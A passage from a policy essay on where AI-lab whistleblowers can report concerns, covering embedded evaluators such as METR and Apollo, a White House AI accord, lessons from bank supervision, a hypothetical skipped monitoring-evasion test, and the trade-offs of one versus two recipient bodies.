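Other evaluators have commercial ties to the developers. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The Federation of American Scientists, which published the proposal by Croxton and colleagues, has since proposed a clearinghouse that would assign auditors neutrally. This would stop companies from choosing a lenient auditor, but it would not by itself determine how much the auditor gets to see.

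### Could embedded evaluators take reports?

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside experts work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These embedded evaluators could be attractive recipients of reports because they understand the technology, know the company and work near potential whistleblowers.

Anthropic has gone further in keeping the promise. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR had begun work under the arrangement. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public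 without revealing the redacted material.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). So a worker there can take a concern to METR with the company's approval. METR could check the claim against internal records and publish its findings, which no American public body can currently do as quickly.

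The arrangement still falls short of a whistleblowing channel. METR can't see legally privileged information, so it might not be able to see the file on the worker's earlier complaint if Anthropic's lawyers had handled it. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, but CNA does not report whether Anthropic agreed. Evaluators on lower tiers have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

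The law is a bigger obstacle. SB 53 and Section 1102.5 protect reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. A worker who told only METR about a dangerous test would probably not have made a protected disclosure. Anthropic's encouragement would help her in a dispute, but it is company policy and can be changed. Legislators could fix this by adding embedded evaluators to the list of protected recipients.

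The risk became clearer when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

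OpenAI gave a different account. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and insisted that it had not fired them for raising concerns. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job is to brief an evaluator can still tell the evaluator too much. But OpenAI hasn't published what the three disclosed, so their former colleagues can't tell where the limit is. Any company that wants evaluators to hear concerns should put in writing what staff may tell them.

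OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors have no access to the company's Slack messages, can talk only to certain people, and won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A worker's report that OpenAI had breached those commitments would fall outside every assessor's assignment.

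Under the terms for Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. The rule reasonably keeps gossip out of a technical report, but it is dangerous for a whistleblower, because asking OpenAI to confirm her account would tell the company what she had said and perhaps who she was. She would do better to point Apollo to a record it could find for itself.

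Private conversations may be hard to arrange. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report that measures under discussion included having company employees observe the embedded teams. This was meant to protect trade secrets, but few people will accuse their manager while a colleague is observing.

### Auditors under the White House accord

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four parts. Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and name an independent committee of its board. The committee receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

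The quoted clauses give workers no way to reach the auditor or the committee. An auditor could still listen to a worker, but the clauses provide for the auditor to report findings only to a committee of the accused company. In the European Union, by contrast, a bank's auditor must by law tell the banking supervisor about serious breaches. A similar duty would make AI auditors much more useful to workers, because a concern raised with the auditor could then reach a public authority.

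The accord would also need to settle who the auditors are. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. A company could therefore meet its commitment with an auditor who never speaks to staff outside the monitoring team.

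### What AI can borrow from bank supervision

Finance suggests three rules for handling reports that the first recipient can't, or shouldn't, handle alone.

The first rule is to name a second body to receive reports about the usual recipient. The ECB has no such body and handles complaints about itself. The EU's AI Office would have the same conflict of interest if a worker reported that safety evidence it had accepted was false. Based on the Danske case, the second body also shouldn't be a committee of the usual recipient's peers.

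The second is a duty to forward reports. In the UK, most of the reports the PRA gets come through the FCA, so workers don't have to pick the right supervisor. In AI, workers are even less likely to choose correctly, because a single test result might concern a securities regulator, an attorney general and a safety institute. The first recipient should pass on the allegation but ask the worker before passing on their name, and it shouldn't forward any hazardous attachment until another body shows a need for it.

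Finally, legislators should name a body to handle matters that no other body covers, such as the accounts of Wirecard's parent company. For AI, such a body might have no power to stop a release, but it could record each report that nobody else would take, question the company, and tell legislators every year which kinds of danger no body was responsible for. LawAI's bioweapon example would then at least appear in an official report on these gaps.

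These rules work in banking partly because of conditions that AI lacks. A bank needs a licence, which its supervisor can help revoke, while an American developer needs no licence to train or release a model. Banking rules are also settled enough that an inspector can compare a bank's capital with a required ratio, but no regulator has set a limit on how much a model may help someone with a pathogen.

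The third difference is that bank supervisors can inspect a bank without waiting for a tip, so a whistleblower adds to what they already know. Transformer notes that many AI dangers could arise while a company is using a model internally, and most public bodies would have no way of learning about them without a whistleblower. The EU's AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate a model, is closer to a bank supervisor than any US body is.

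Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established process. More people would help, but the comparison would still be inaccurate because bank examiners have a legal right to be there and METR is there by invitation.

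### A model supplied to a government agency

Suppose a large frontier developer in California has published a safety framework in which it promises not to release a model until outsiders have tested whether the model can evade monitoring. Its executives skip this test on a new model to meet the deadline of a contract with a federal agency, which then uses the model to process benefit claims. An engineer finds the email in which the executives agreed to skip the test.

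Telling the executives would achieve little, since they made the decision. The engineer needs to report to a body outside the company, and which body is best changes because the government is a customer.

California's attorney general has the clearest jurisdiction, because a company that breaks its framework violates SB 53, and state law protects the whistleblower's report. But the federal agency holds part of the evidence, and a state official can't easily compel it to hand that evidence over. The company might also argue that supplying the model to one customer isn't a release, or that its federal contract governed the testing. A successful case would punish the company but might not remove the model from the agency.

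The agency could stop using the model the day it receives the report, but its managers have a reason not to, because they chose the model and would have to explain the disruption. The engineer could instead write to the agency's inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct and can subpoena a contractor's records. An inspector general is more independent than those managers, though the president can dismiss many inspectors general.

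Federal law offers her some protection on this route. The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2013 protects employees of federal contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or a violation of law related to a federal contract. They may report to an inspector general or a member of Congress, among others. A report of a broken promise about testing would qualify more easily if the contract required the company to follow its framework.

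*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a more extreme case, in which the US government develops the most advanced AI itself. It suggests extending the 2013 act's danger standard to workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. It also proposes a dissent channel in which a surrogate argues the worker's case so that the worker can stay anonymous. The channel would have to resolve the dispute, not just record it. An agency that buys a model could set up a similar channel, with the inspector general's staff as the surrogate.

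The remaining candidates do worse, each for its own reason:

- The US attorney general could act if the company lied about testing to get paid, but the Justice Department also defends federal agencies in court.
- The SEC would have a case only if the company had misled investors, for instance by telling them that it always follows its framework.
- A congressional committee could question both the company and the agency, which few other bodies can do. A committee run by the president's party might protect the agency, and one run by his opponents might exaggerate the failure.
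- CAISI could run the missing test if the company agreed, but it belongs to the same executive branch as the customer.
- Croxton and colleagues' incident hub would share credible threats with leaders at several departments, including Homeland Security and Defense. One of them could be the customer in a case like this.
- A dedicated AI office would have the skill to understand the missing test. If it answered to the president, it would also share the government's interest in defending the purchase.
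- An embedded evaluator might confirm that the test never took place. But Anthropic keeps customer data off limits even to METR, and here the customer is the agency.
- A nonprofit adviser could help the engineer choose between these routes, as long as she kept the contract's confidential details to herself.

Her best choice today is probably to write to both the state attorney general and the inspector general. The attorney general can enforce the framework, the inspector general can look into the agency's side of the matter, and neither depends on the other. She should see a lawyer first, especially if any material is classified, because ordinary whistleblower protections may not cover disclosing it to a state official.

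### One recipient or two?

A single national office would be easier to find, could concentrate scarce experts, and would see patterns across companies. It would also keep dangerous details in one place. But in the engineer's case, one conflict of interest at that office would be enough to suppress her report, and she would have nowhere else to send it.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that any one body wrongly dismisses 30% of true reports, wrongly upholds 5% of false ones, and has a 2% chance of leaking a document it holds. If two bodies each receive every report and judge it independently, the chances change as follows:

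| | One recipient | Two recipients |
|---|---|---|
| True report dismissed by every recipient | 30% | 9% |
| False report upheld by at least one | 5% | About 10% |
| Document leaked by at least one | 2% | About 4% |

Adding a second recipient is easily worth the extra risk of a leak when the report concerns an ordinary broken promise, but doubling that risk might not be worth it for a transcript that explains how to make a nerve agent. The benefit also depends on the two bodies reaching their own conclusions. If the second reads the first one's memo and agrees with it, the chance of dismissal stays close to 30%, even though the public has paid for two reviews. Two separate inquiries also take up more of the company's time and give it two opportunities to work out who complained.

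Legislators could get most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks by limiting the second recipient's role. A dedicated office would receive every report and store the evidence. A second body would automatically get a short notice of each report, with the date, the company and the kind of danger, but not the worker's name or any hazardous attachments. It would open the full file only if the worker appealed, the first office missed a deadline, or the report concerned the first office or a government customer.

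The second body should be outside the executive branch. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office is a plausible choice, because it audits federal agencies on behalf of Congress and is not responsible for promoting the AI industry. It would need stronger powers over private developers and a few staff who can interpret model evaluations, though far fewer than an office that had to investigate every report from the beginning would need.
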